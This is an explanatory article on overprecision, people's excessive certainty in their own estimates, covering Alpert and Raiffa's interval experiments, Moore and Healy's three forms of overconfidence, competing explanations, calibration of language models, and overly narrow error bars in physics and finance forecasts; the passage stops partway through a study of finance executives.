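# Overprecision: excessive certainty in the accuracy of one's own estimates

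## What overprecision is and how it was found

Overprecision is excessive certainty in the accuracy of one's own beliefs. A person shows it by estimating a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, with a range that is too narrow given what they know. High and low guesses are both overprecise if they leave too little room for being wrong. Psychologists treat overprecision as one form of overconfidence, alongside overestimation (an inflated view of one's own performance or chances) and overplacement (an unjustified belief that one is better than others).

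### Intervals, quantiles and hit rates

Researchers usually measure overprecision with subjective intervals, which are ranges that a person says will contain the true value with a stated probability. Someone who says there is a 90% chance that the Nile is between 5,000 and 8,000 kilometres long has given a 90% subjective interval. It expresses a belief, unlike the confidence interval of classical statistics, which a statistician computes from data.

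The ends of such an interval are quantiles, the values below which a person puts a given share of probability. If the Nile guesser thinks the true length is as likely to be below her interval as above it, 5,000 is her 5% quantile and 8,000 is her 95% quantile. In older papers, the term is "fractile." A full belief distribution spreads 100% of the probability over all possible outcomes, so it gives a probability for every range.

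One interval cannot show whether the person who gave it is overprecise, since even a perfect judge's 90% intervals should miss the true value one time in ten. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, makes the same point about single statements. Giving a statement a probability of 0.7 may have been reasonable even if it turns out false, but something is wrong if only 25 of 10,000 such statements turn out true. So researchers collect many intervals and compute the hit rate, the share that contain the true value. A person is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that their 90% intervals have a 90% hit rate.

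Suppose a person states ten 90% intervals and six contain the true value, a hit rate of 60%. If the ten questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated person would score six or lower only about 1.3% of the time, so the result is evidence against perfect calibration. But a score of exactly six is almost as likely for someone whose long-run hit rate is 80% (about 9%) as for someone whose rate is 40% (about 11%), so ten answers barely distinguish a slightly overprecise person from a severely overprecise one. When many people take the test, some will also score low by chance. Among 80 perfectly calibrated students, about one should score six or lower.

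The choice of questions can also distort the results. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about deceptive items, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which people tend to get wrong. A few of these among ten questions would make almost anyone look overconfident. Researchers usually deal with this by asking many questions and pooling many people's answers, but this hides differences between individuals.

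### Alpert and Raiffa's experiment

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa at Harvard gave the classic demonstration of overprecision in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*. Decision analysts often need an expert's probability distribution for an unknown number, and Alpert and Raiffa wanted to know how well untrained people can supply one. The paper circulated as a draft from 1969 and was published in 1982. By 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues were calling it "surely the most referenced rough draft in the literature of decision making".

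The participants were students in Harvard Business School courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. They gave five quantiles for each of several quantities, such as the proportion of respondents who preferred bourbon to Scotch. Everyone gave the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, but in the first experiment the outer two varied by subgroup. One subgroup gave the 1% and 99% quantiles, so only 2% of true values should have fallen outside them, but 46% did. A second subgroup gave the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% of true values fell outside, when only 0.2% should have. The instructions for the other two subgroups described the outer values in words instead of probabilities. In one, 47% of true values fell outside the "minimum" and "maximum" possible values, and in the other, 38% fell outside values that the students considered "astonishingly" low or high.

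The second subgroup had a far stricter target than the first, yet its miss rate was hardly lower. The students do not seem to have distinguished much between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand.

Alpert and Raiffa then ran three more groups, this time with feedback. Each group answered ten questions, received a detailed report on how it had done, and answered ten new ones. Alpert and Raiffa also urged them to widen their ranges. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) quote one line in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*: "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" The hit rates below follow from the figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulate.

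| Group | Hit rate of 50% intervals | Hit rate of 98% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups 2 and 3, before feedback | 33% | 61% |
| Groups 2 and 3, after feedback | 44% | 77% |
| Group 4, before feedback | 36% | 79% |
| Group 4, after feedback | 43% | 91% |
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 98% |

Before feedback, true values fell outside the middle 50% range about twice as often as inside it. Feedback helped every group. Groups 2 and 3 improved by more percentage points, but group 4, which came from a decision analysis course for students of other departments, cut its misses on the 98% intervals by more than half, from 21% to 9%. Groups 2 and 3 still missed with 23% of their 98% intervals, more than ten times the 2% expected. The second set of questions was new, so differences in difficulty could account for some of the improvement. Later researchers tried longer training.

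For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth curve to the three middle quantiles and read the outer ones off the curve. This brought no improvement, which suggests that the students' middle ranges were too narrow as well, and that the problem was not just a poor feel for very small probabilities. The middle ranges did better on the two questions about the students' own group, such as the one about bourbon, where they contained 58% of true values, slightly more than they should have. Even on those questions, 17% of true values fell outside the outermost quantiles.

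Other researchers soon got similar results. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that Hession and McCarthy (1974) urged 37 graduate students to check that their middle ranges captured half the probability. Most students who adjusted their ranges made them narrower, and only 25% of true values fell inside. Brown (1973) gave participants long historical records along with the questions, such as eight years of the consumer price index before asking for a future value. For 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the historical minimum to the historical maximum would have contained the true value. Even so, 42% of the participants' 98% intervals missed the true value.

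The main exception was weather forecasting. Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature. In two experiments, 27% and 21% of temperatures fell outside these intervals, close to the ideal 25%. But Staël von Holstein's participants (1971), who forecast average temperatures and rainfall over periods of up to five days, were poorly calibrated.

### Three things that go by the name of overconfidence

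For decades researchers used the word "overconfidence" for several different things, including overprecision. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy sorted the literature into three forms. They estimated that about 64% of empirical studies had examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement. Many researchers had assumed that all three have the same psychological causes.

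Suppose a student answers three of ten quiz questions correctly. If she believes she got five right, she has overestimated her score. If she believes hers was the best score in the class when half the class did better, she has overplaced herself. If she is 90% sure of ranges like "between four and six right," but such ranges contain her true score on only six quizzes in ten, she is overprecise. She could also be overprecise while underestimating her score, by being far too sure that she got nothing right.

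The most popular way of studying overconfidence cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. In a 1977 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then asked for the probability, from 50% to 100%, that the answer was right. Participants' confidence systematically exceeded their accuracy, but this gap can be described as either overestimation or overprecision. Suppose someone averages 80% confidence over ten such questions and gets six right. She overestimated her score, because she expected eight correct answers, and she was also overprecise, because she was 80% sure but right only 60% of the time.

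To tell overprecision from overestimation, a researcher needs a task on which a person can be too sure and too pessimistic at once. That is impossible on a question with two options, such as "precious stone" and "liqueur", because someone who is excessively sure that one is wrong is also excessively sure that the other is right, and would have picked it. By Moore and Healy's count, about 74% of the studies of overestimation used this item-by-item method. They recommend asking people to estimate their total score instead, since a person can be far too certain of a score that is too low.

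### Why the first two forms reverse

Separating the forms also showed that task difficulty affects overestimation and overplacement in opposite ways. People tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. But most people rate themselves above the median at easy tasks such as driving, and below it at hard ones such as juggling or riding a unicycle. Moore and Healy attribute both patterns to people having imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's. As a result, people's estimates of themselves shift toward what they expected beforehand, and their estimates of others shift further.

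In the model, a quiz score is the sum of the quiz's ease, which raises or lowers everyone's score together, and the individual's own skill or luck. After the quiz but before seeing any marks, a person's gut feeling about her score equals the true score plus some noise.

Suppose a quiz taker expected to score 5 out of 10, with a variance of 4 for the ease of the quiz, 4 for individual skill and 1 for noise. After the quiz, her gut feeling is that she scored 9, which is 4 points more than she expected. Ease and skill, the two parts of her real score, account for 8 of the total variance of 9, so she should raise her estimate by 8/9 of those 4 points, to 5 + (8/9 × 4), or about 8.6. Her skill and the noise don't affect another person's score, so she should raise her estimate for that person only by the 4/9 due to the ease of the quiz, to 5 + (4/9 × 4), or about 6.8.

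In the estimate of one's own score, the weight on the prior expectation is the noise variance divided by the total variance (1/9). In the estimate of someone else's score, it is the sum of the noise and skill variances divided by the total variance (5/9). The online copy of Moore and Healy's article also includes skill variance in the numerator for one's own score. This must be a slip, because with no noise a person's estimate should equal her gut feeling exactly, as Moore and Healy write, and the formula gives that result only if skill variance is left out of the numerator.

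Suppose the quiz was easy and everyone scored 9. She underestimates her own score by 0.4 points and the others' by 2.2, so she believes she is well ahead when they are tied. If the quiz was hard, everyone scored 1 and her gut feeling was 1, the same calculation gives estimates of 1.4 for herself and 3.2 for the others. She overestimates her score but still thinks she did worse than everyone else. Neither error requires vanity, and the argument doesn't require people to be perfect at probability, only that their estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and what they experienced.

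### The experiment with all three measures

Moore and Healy tested this on 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Before each quiz, and again after it but before seeing the answers, the students estimated the probability of each of the 11 possible scores for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. After marking their own quiz, they estimated the probabilities for the other person again. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates. A student earned $2 for putting 100% on the right score, nothing for 100% on a wrong one, and about $1.09 for spreading the probability evenly.

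The table shows the results after the quiz but before marking. Overplacement here means the lead a student believed they had over the other person minus their actual lead.

| Quiz | Mean score | Mean estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

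Both measures change sign between easy and hard quizzes, in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. The students saw full results after every round but did not steadily get better at estimating their scores over the 18 rounds.

To measure overprecision, Moore and Healy took from each belief distribution the range of scores that came closest to a 90% interval. On average, these ranges covered about 3 of the 11 possible scores, and students gave them a 90.5% chance of containing the actual score. They contained it 73.1% of the time. That figure was 55.1% before the quiz and 85.6% after it, so the students were much better calibrated once they had seen the questions.

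The design probably lowered the first of those figures. A third of the quizzes were nearly impossible and a third nearly trivial, so a student who sensibly expected a score around 5 would miss on both. But the design cannot fully explain the result, because confidence exceeded accuracy in every round, including late ones, when the students had seen plenty of extreme scores. The same was true at every level of difficulty, for students' estimates of themselves and of others, and for 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% intervals.

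*Wide of the Mark* (Moore, Carter and Yang, 2015) calls overprecision the "most robust" form of overconfidence, in the sense that it varied a lot in size but did not turn into underprecision. The other two forms turn into their opposites when the task gets easier or harder. In earlier work, Moore and Healy found that different ways of asking people about their uncertainty (elicitation formats) also changed the amount of overprecision without reversing it.

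Overprecision is not universal, however. Pitz (1974), whose work Lichtenstein and colleagues review, asked participants for ranges that should contain the truth a third of the time. Their ranges did so 23% of the time for the populations of countries and 27% of the time for the heights of well-known buildings. For the ages of famous people, which they presumably knew more about, the figure was 47%, which is underprecision.

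People have some sense of how much they don't know. In Moore and Healy's data, students whose estimates were further from the truth tended to give wider ranges after the quiz (a correlation of 0.54 for their own scores), but the ranges were still too narrow.

The theory that accounts for the other two forms does not explain overprecision. The quiz taker with the gut feeling of 9 should have a standard deviation of about 0.94 around her estimate of 8.6. Her 90% interval then runs from about 7 to the top of the scale, and over many quizzes such intervals would contain her score about 90% of the time. Noisy information makes her estimates shrink, but it should also make her ranges wide. She would be overprecise only if she thought her information was better than it is, and nothing in the model leads her to think so. Moore and Healy write that "our theory has little to say" about when to expect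 overprecision.

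## Why stated intervals come out too narrow

An explanation of overprecision has to show why people give ranges that are too narrow for how much they don't know. Most attempts start from the puzzling fact that the same people can look severely or only mildly overprecise, depending on the format in which they are asked for their estimates.

### How the question changes the answer

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people for 80% intervals on questions such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. In one format, people gave a single range. In another, they gave a lower bound with a 90% chance of being below the truth and, separately, an upper bound with a 90% chance of being above it. The two requests are equivalent for someone who leaves equal probability on each side of the range. But Dorst and Mandelkern report in *The case for overconfidence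 is overstated* that single ranges contained the true value 39% of the time and pairs of bounds 57%. Soll and Klayman suggested that producing each bound separately works rather like the advice to consider the opposite, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020).

Overprecision shrinks further when people judge an interval instead of producing one. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked people for 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, then asked them how often their intervals would be right. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* reports that the answers were around 50%, close to the hit rate that researchers typically find for 90% intervals. Winman, Hansson and Juslin similarly found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that overconfidence almost vanished when participants estimated the probability that an interval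 contained the quantity.

The requested probability has surprisingly little effect on the width of people's intervals. Dorst and Mandelkern describe an experiment in which 99% and 75% intervals did not differ significantly in width. If people simply believed they knew more than they do, their excess certainty should show up in every question format. They seem to have a better sense of their uncertainty than their intervals express.

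### Small samples from memory

Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) explained the gap between producing intervals and judging them with what they called the "naive intuitive statistician." Someone who doesn't know the population of Spain recalls a few comparable countries and uses them as a guide. She describes this sample accurately but mistakenly treats it as if it were the full set of comparable countries.

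Suppose a person estimates an unknown value from four cases she recalls, and all five values are drawn from the same normal distribution. She calculates the mean of the four cases and their standard deviation, dividing the sum of squared deviations by four, as one would for a complete population. Her interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean, which would enclose 90% of a normal population, but it will contain the unknown value only about 71% of the time.

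A sample of four cases usually misses the extremes, so its standard deviation is on average about 80% of the population's. Its mean also usually differs from the population mean, which makes the variance of the distance between the sample mean and a new value 5/4 of the population variance. A statistician would allow for both problems by using the t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The naive interval extends only 1.645 × √(3/4) ÷ √(5/4), or about 1.27, to either side of the centre of that distribution and covers 71% of it. An interval would have to be about 1.85 times as wide to cover 90%.

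Now suppose someone gives her a range that contains 90% of the population and asks how likely it is to contain the unknown value. Each of the four cases she recalls has a 90% chance of falling inside the range. If all four do, she says 100%, and if three do, she says 75%. Any one answer is crude, but the average over many such judgments is 90%, because the share of a sample that falls in a fixed range is an unbiased estimate of the population's share. By contrast, the spread of a small sample, computed this way, is too small on average.

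So the account explains the format effect without assuming vanity or carelessness, but it explains the size of overprecision less well. The same calculation gives a hit rate of 83% for someone who recalls ten cases and 48% for someone who recalls two. To produce the commonly observed rate of about 50%, people would have to rely on roughly two cases, or something else must also be narrowing their intervals. The calculation also assumes that the recalled cases are a fair sample. If they are all misleading in the same direction, the hit rate will be even lower, and people's judgments of intervals given to them will no longer be reliable either.

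### Ways of being wrong that people don't consider

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposed a broader explanation, that people neglect the ways they could be wrong. There can be too many to consider. For example, a forecaster may allow for random variation around a trend without asking whether the trend will continue. Moore argues that this also explains the format effects, since some questions make people think of more ways they could be wrong.

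*Real and Assumed Information* (Augenblick, Backus and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal model. The people in it adopt one plausible assumption, forget that it is an assumption, and reason correctly from there. In a simple example, a person starts out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true. Of two news sources, one is reliable and the other is pure noise, and each is equally likely to be the reliable one. The paper doesn't specify how accurate the reliable source is, so suppose it is right 90% of the time.

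The person receives a "yes" report from source 1. If she assumes that source 1 is the reliable one, she is 90% sure the answer is yes. If she assumes that source 2 is the reliable one, the report gives her no information and she stays at 50%. Someone who considered both possibilities would average the two probabilities and be 70% sure.

The variance of a yes-or-no quantity with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. Someone who assumes source 1 gets a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and someone who assumes source 2 gets 0.25. If people pick an assumption at random, their variances average 0.17. Someone who considers both possibilities gets 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. People who make an assumption are therefore too certain on average, even though those who pick source 2 are less certain than they should be. People who make an assumption are also less accurate, with squared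 errors that average 0.25. The squared errors of the person who considers both average 0.21, as she expects.

More evidence can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. After one report, people who assume they know which source is reliable are on average 70% confident in their answer and right 60% of the time. After both reports, each person follows her favoured source and is 90% confident, but that source is reliable only half the time, so she is right 70% of the time and the gap has grown from 10 points to 20. In this model, new facts tend to raise confidence, while considering another interpretation of the same facts tends to lower it. Two people who trust different sources can also disagree sharply, and swapping reports won't help, because each thinks the other's source is worthless.

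*Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project* (2024) describes a plan to test the theory on 600 online participants. Participants see scatterplots of sales over time, predict a future value and state how uncertain they are. Part of the true uncertainty comes from scatter around the trend line, and part comes from not knowing the line's slope. Doubling the distance to the forecast date quadruples the second part and leaves the first unchanged. Drawing the true line on the plot removes the second part. Ideal forecasters would widen their forecasts by the full amount for either kind of uncertainty. In the theory's extreme form, people respond fully to the scatter and not at all to doubt about the slope. According to Augenblick and colleagues, a companion paper has evidence that ignoring such uncertainty leads to overprecision and to disagreement among people with the same information.

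### Knowing that one doesn't know

In an earlier paper, *Wide of the Mark*, Moore, Carter and Yang asked people about chance events with known probabilities, such as where a ball will land after bouncing through rows of pegs. People's belief distributions were wider than the true distributions, which seemed to contradict the idea that intervals are too narrow. Yet their intervals still had low hit rates.

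Soll and colleagues resolved this by separating randomness in the world from ignorance about it. Suppose the balls land at position 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. A participant expects an average of 14 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Her distribution is wider than the real one, but her 90% interval runs from about 9.9 to 18.1 and contains only 52% of the balls. Since she wasn't sure where the centre was, she should have given a much wider interval than someone who knew the machine well.

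In three experiments, Soll and colleagues tested whether people make this allowance, using everyday quantities such as commuting times, incomes and temperatures in American cities. In the first, 594 participants spread probability over a set of categories. On average, their distributions were slightly more concentrated than the real ones, though this varied by topic, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Telling some of them the median made their distributions more accurate but no narrower. In the second experiment, the researchers told people the most common category for some questions and then stopped, or did the reverse. Even this obvious loss or gain of information had no measurable effect on how widely people spread their probabilities.

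The third experiment, with 960 participants, examined the cause more directly. One group picked the category they thought was most common, such as commutes of 15 to 29 minutes, and gave the probability that a randomly chosen person would fall in it. Another group estimated the share of people in the most common category, whichever it was. The first group's answers should have been lower, because the category they picked might be the wrong one, but the two groups' averages over all topics were almost the same.

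| Question | Average answer | Actual figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share in the most common category, whichever it is | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Probability of falling in the category the participant chose | 41.0% | 28.0% |

People were roughly right about how varied the world is, but made almost no net allowance for being wrong about it. That fits Moore's theory and the model of Augenblick and colleagues, though "neglect" isn't quite the right word, because people's probabilities varied with their confidence. Soll and colleagues asked participants how confident they were of identifying the most common category. Those who were "not at all confident" gave probabilities about 14 points lower than the corresponding estimates of the category's share, which is the right direction. Those who were "extremely confident" gave probabilities 15 points higher, which can't be right, since even perfect knowledge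 of the category would only make the two numbers equal. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average their ignorance with the randomness in the world, when they should add the two. If so, reminding people of their ignorance won't be enough to fix their ranges.

### Are people trying to be informative?

Dorst and Mandelkern offer a more charitable explanation. In ordinary conversation, people who are unsure of an answer want to be accurate, but they also want to be informative by ruling out alternatives. A guest who expects to arrive at about half past five doesn't say "between five and eight," even if that is her 90% interval. Dorst and Mandelkern cite estimates that people would have to make their intuitive ranges 5 to 17 times as wide to reach 90% hit rates, and answers that wide would often be useless. On this view, people asked for a 90% interval give their usual kind of guess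 and largely ignore the unfamiliar percentage.

The tradeoff between accuracy and informativeness accounts for the format effects. When people are asked what range the population of the United Kingdom falls in, 60–80 million rules out more possibilities than 50–100 million, so people who want to be informative tend to give narrow ranges. When the question asks for a lower bound, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million," so that pressure disappears. It also disappears when people estimate how many of their ten intervals are correct. In an experiment that Dorst and Mandelkern describe, the average estimate was six. They also simulated agents with perfectly calibrated beliefs who traded accuracy for informativeness, and the agents' intervals were severely overprecise.

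A comparison of experts and novices fits this view. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego about the IT industry and about the university. Experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained the truth no more often than novices' intervals did. The experts seem to have used their extra knowledge to give more informative answers. But the model of Augenblick and colleagues could also produce this pattern, because in that model more evidence raises both confidence and accuracy.

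In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that it would still be irrational to give narrow ranges if people understood the request and were paid for being calibrated. Dorst replied that most experiments don't offer suitable incentives. Paying for hits rewards absurdly wide intervals. Paying people for getting exactly 90% of their intervals right also fails, because someone could give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certain to miss.

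Robert Winkler published a way around this in 1972. His score adds a penalty equal to the interval's width and a further penalty for a miss. For a 90% interval, the further penalty is 20 times the distance between the true value and the nearest end. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the width penalty, but reduces the miss penalty by 20 whenever the true value lies above it. This lowers the expected total until the chance of the true value lying above falls to 5%. The same holds for the lower end, so the best strategy is to state one's honest 5% and 95% quantiles.

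Evidence from other tasks suggests that the wish to be informative only partly explains overprecision. In the third experiment by Soll and colleagues, people gave a probability for a fixed category, so a higher number was no more informative than a lower one. They also earned bonuses, averaging only $0.87, under a rule that rewarded honest answers. Their confidence still exceeded the truth by 13 points. Moore and Healy's students, who were also paid for honest probabilities, were overprecise about their quiz scores.

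In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore (2013) inferred people's certainty from their estimates instead of asking about confidence. They had people estimate quantities such as local temperatures, and varied the penalties for guessing too high or too low. For example, suppose someone's best guess is 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 5, and the penalty for each degree too high is three times the penalty for each degree too low. Her best answer is her 25% quantile, or about 16.6 degrees. If she says 18.5, she is acting as if her standard deviation were only 2.2.

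Mannes and Moore found that people adjusted their estimates less than their knowledge warranted. The wish to give an informative range can't explain this, because nobody asked for a range. But people might have stayed too close to their first guess for another reason, such as reluctance to move away from it, so the result doesn't prove that their underlying beliefs were too narrow. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that the researchers could counteract the behaviour only with false feedback that inflated people's errors by a factor of 2.5.

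### Language models

Moore's theory covers any system that has to judge from incomplete information, including an artificial one. Language models also state intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) introduced FermiEval, a test made of rough estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. They tested small, cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both released in 2024. On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the true answer 65% of the time.

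The models showed two patterns also found in human experiments. First, they barely responded to the requested probability. GPT-4o-mini's 90%, 95% and 99% intervals had hit rates of 63%, 59% and 64%. Second, the format mattered. When a language model generates text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or number. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different powers of ten, and the hit rates rose to 85%, 89% and 90%. The model's internal probabilities therefore contained information about its uncertainty that its written intervals did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of its full distribution each time it answers, a hypothesis similar to the sampling account.

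Larger and newer models also give intervals that are too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models at the end of 2025, on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.6% and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 9.5%, so capability helped. Letting models reason for longer produced relatively wider intervals, but these did not consistently contain the true value more often. Longer reasoning may help little if it stays within the same assumptions, though the experiment did not examine what the models reasoned about.

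Models look much better on questions that ask for a probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released between 2024 and mid-2025 and found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Most models were underconfident on easy tests. These figures come from the item-by-item method, which can't separate overprecision from overestimation, so the underconfidence isn't evidence that overprecision reverses on easy tests.

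In one of their tests, the task is closer to judging a given interval. A model estimates the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and current age, and gives the probability that the estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues compared these probabilities with official American life tables. The five models designed to reason before answering gave an average probability of 53.5%, close to the true 54.2%. The other six gave an average of 66.5%, when the true probability was 52.8%. Across all eleven models, the average was still far too high for the hardest margin, one year (34.2% against a true 9.6%), but too low for 20 years (80.5% against 92.0%).

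The contrast with the intervals that Hobor and colleagues collected resembles the human gap between judging and producing, but the models and questions were different, and some models may have seen the life tables in training. Language models also aren't an independent test of theories about people, because they learn from human writing and may have copied human habits along with human knowledge. In the life expectancy test, the models without built-in reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, as people tend to do. Training on human ratings could also make models give more confident, informative answers if raters prefer them. The models' overprecision shows that the bias can arise without vanity or fear of looking ignorant, but it doesn't show whether the cause is neglect, small samples or a learned preference for saying something useful.

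## Overprecision in physics, corporate finance and AI timelines

Physicists and finance executives have more to lose by being too sure than people answering trivia questions do, because they estimate numbers that matter in their work. Later events have shown that their ranges also missed the truth far too often. Forecasts about AI are harder to judge because many of them have yet to come due.

### Error bars on physical constants

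A physicist who measures a constant reports a value and an uncertainty, usually a standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true value should lie within two standard deviations of the reported one about 95% of the time. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published 1986) examined how accurate such reported uncertainties are. One of their examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which turned out 15 years later to be off by three standard deviations because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

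Henrion and Fischhoff also counted how often a new measurement fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. This should happen about 2% of the time, but *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) puts the actual share at between about 10% and 40%. The cutoff corresponds to a 98% interval, and the 98% intervals that Alpert and Raiffa's students gave before feedback missed the true value 21% to 39% of the time.

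The 2% benchmark is slightly unfair to the physicists because it treats the new measurement as exact. If the old and new measurements were equally accurate, differences this large would occur about 10% of the time even with perfect error bars. But Bailey reports in *Not Normal* (2016) that new measurements of constants are typically about 1.8 times as precise as the best earlier one. With that difference in precision, the expected share is about 4%, still well below what Henrion and Fischhoff found.

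Bailey's own check avoids the problem by including the uncertainty of both measurements in each comparison. He collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. For each pair, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²), where u₁ and u₂ are the two reported standard deviations.

| Measurements | Pairs that differ by more than 2 combined standard deviations | By more than 5 |
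| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

The error bars are least reliable for large differences. For physical constants, 42% of pairs of measurements differ by more than one combined standard deviation, which isn't far above the expected 32%. But to cover 95% of the differences, a range would have to extend 7.2 combined standard deviations in each direction instead of 2. Bailey attributes the extreme cases to mistakes and to effects that nobody had thought of. For example, physicists at the LEP particle collider spent five years measuring the mass of the Z boson before they discovered that electric currents leaking from nearby railway lines were disturbing the magnets.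 This is the kind of neglect that Moore describes.

Results disagree the most in the comparisons between laboratories, where participants measure the same sample without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. This suggests that in other fields, knowledge of earlier results makes new ones agree more closely, although the difference could also come from the tasks, which aren't the same as those in the other rows. Bailey also found that physics measurements agree better when they are close in time.

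### The speed of light

Past measurements of the speed of light show how this can happen. Those below, in kilometres per second, come from Isaac (2022), *Escape from Zanzibar*. The last column gives each measurement's distance from 299,792.5, the value an international scientific union adopted in 1957, divided by that measurement's stated error.

| Measurement | Value | Distance from the 1957 value |
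| --- | --- | --- |
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.2 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 0.8 |

In 1942, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which was wrong by about four standard deviations. The error bars on the individual measurements were less bad than his. Combining measurements justifies a smaller error bar only if their errors are independent, and these measurements all erred in the same direction.

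Birge also gave his name to the standard test for error bars that are too small, the Birge ratio. To compute it, one averages the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and divides each measurement's distance from that average by its stated error. One then squares these numbers, adds them up, divides by the number of measurements minus one, and takes the square root. A ratio near 1 means the measurements scatter about as much as their error bars imply, while a ratio of 2 means they scatter twice as much.

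The ratio for the full set of eight measurements in the table is about 1.7. Independent measurements with accurate error bars would produce a value that high only about 0.4% of the time. For the four measurements available in 1942, the ratio is about 0.2. The test would not have revealed a problem then, because it detects disagreement and these measurements agreed. Their agreement was suspiciously close, since independent measurements with those error bars would be so close together only about 1% of the time.

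Birge's explanation, given in 1957, was that precise experiments have many technical problems at first, and the investigator keeps looking for sources of error "until he gets a result close to the accepted value. Then he stops!" Each error bar may have fairly reflected the problems the investigator knew about, but the decision to stop looking depended on the accepted value.

Birge had contributed to the excess certainty himself. The 1935 experiment produced almost 3,000 observations, with a sharp peak and long tails. He treated the peak as the good data and calculated the ±6 from it. Using the spread of all the observations, ±13.3, would have put the modern value well under two standard deviations away.

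Radar helped to expose the error during the Second World War, when British engineers who guided bombers by timing radio signals found that the official speed of light gave them the wrong distances. Carl Aslakson found the same discrepancy in an American surveying system. After checking his equipment and calculations, he calculated the speed from known distances as 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair had independently analysed the discrepancy for the Army Map Service, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s.

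Published error bars differ somewhat from subjective intervals. Under modern measurement guidelines, scientists are supposed to justify each source of uncertainty separately and, Isaac notes, not add an arbitrary allowance for unknown problems. A physicist could follow these guidelines, publish ±4 and privately expect a larger error. The record shows that readers should not take the error bars at face value, but it is weaker evidence about what the physicists believed.

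### Finance chiefs and the stock market

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) uses more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500 stock index, collected between June 2001 and March 2011 from American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers. Each executive gave an expected return for the next year, a low figure that they thought the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures bound an 80% interval.

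The actual return fell inside these intervals only 36% of the time, even though the executives answered a separate question for each bound, a format that reduced overprecision in Soll and Klayman's experiments.

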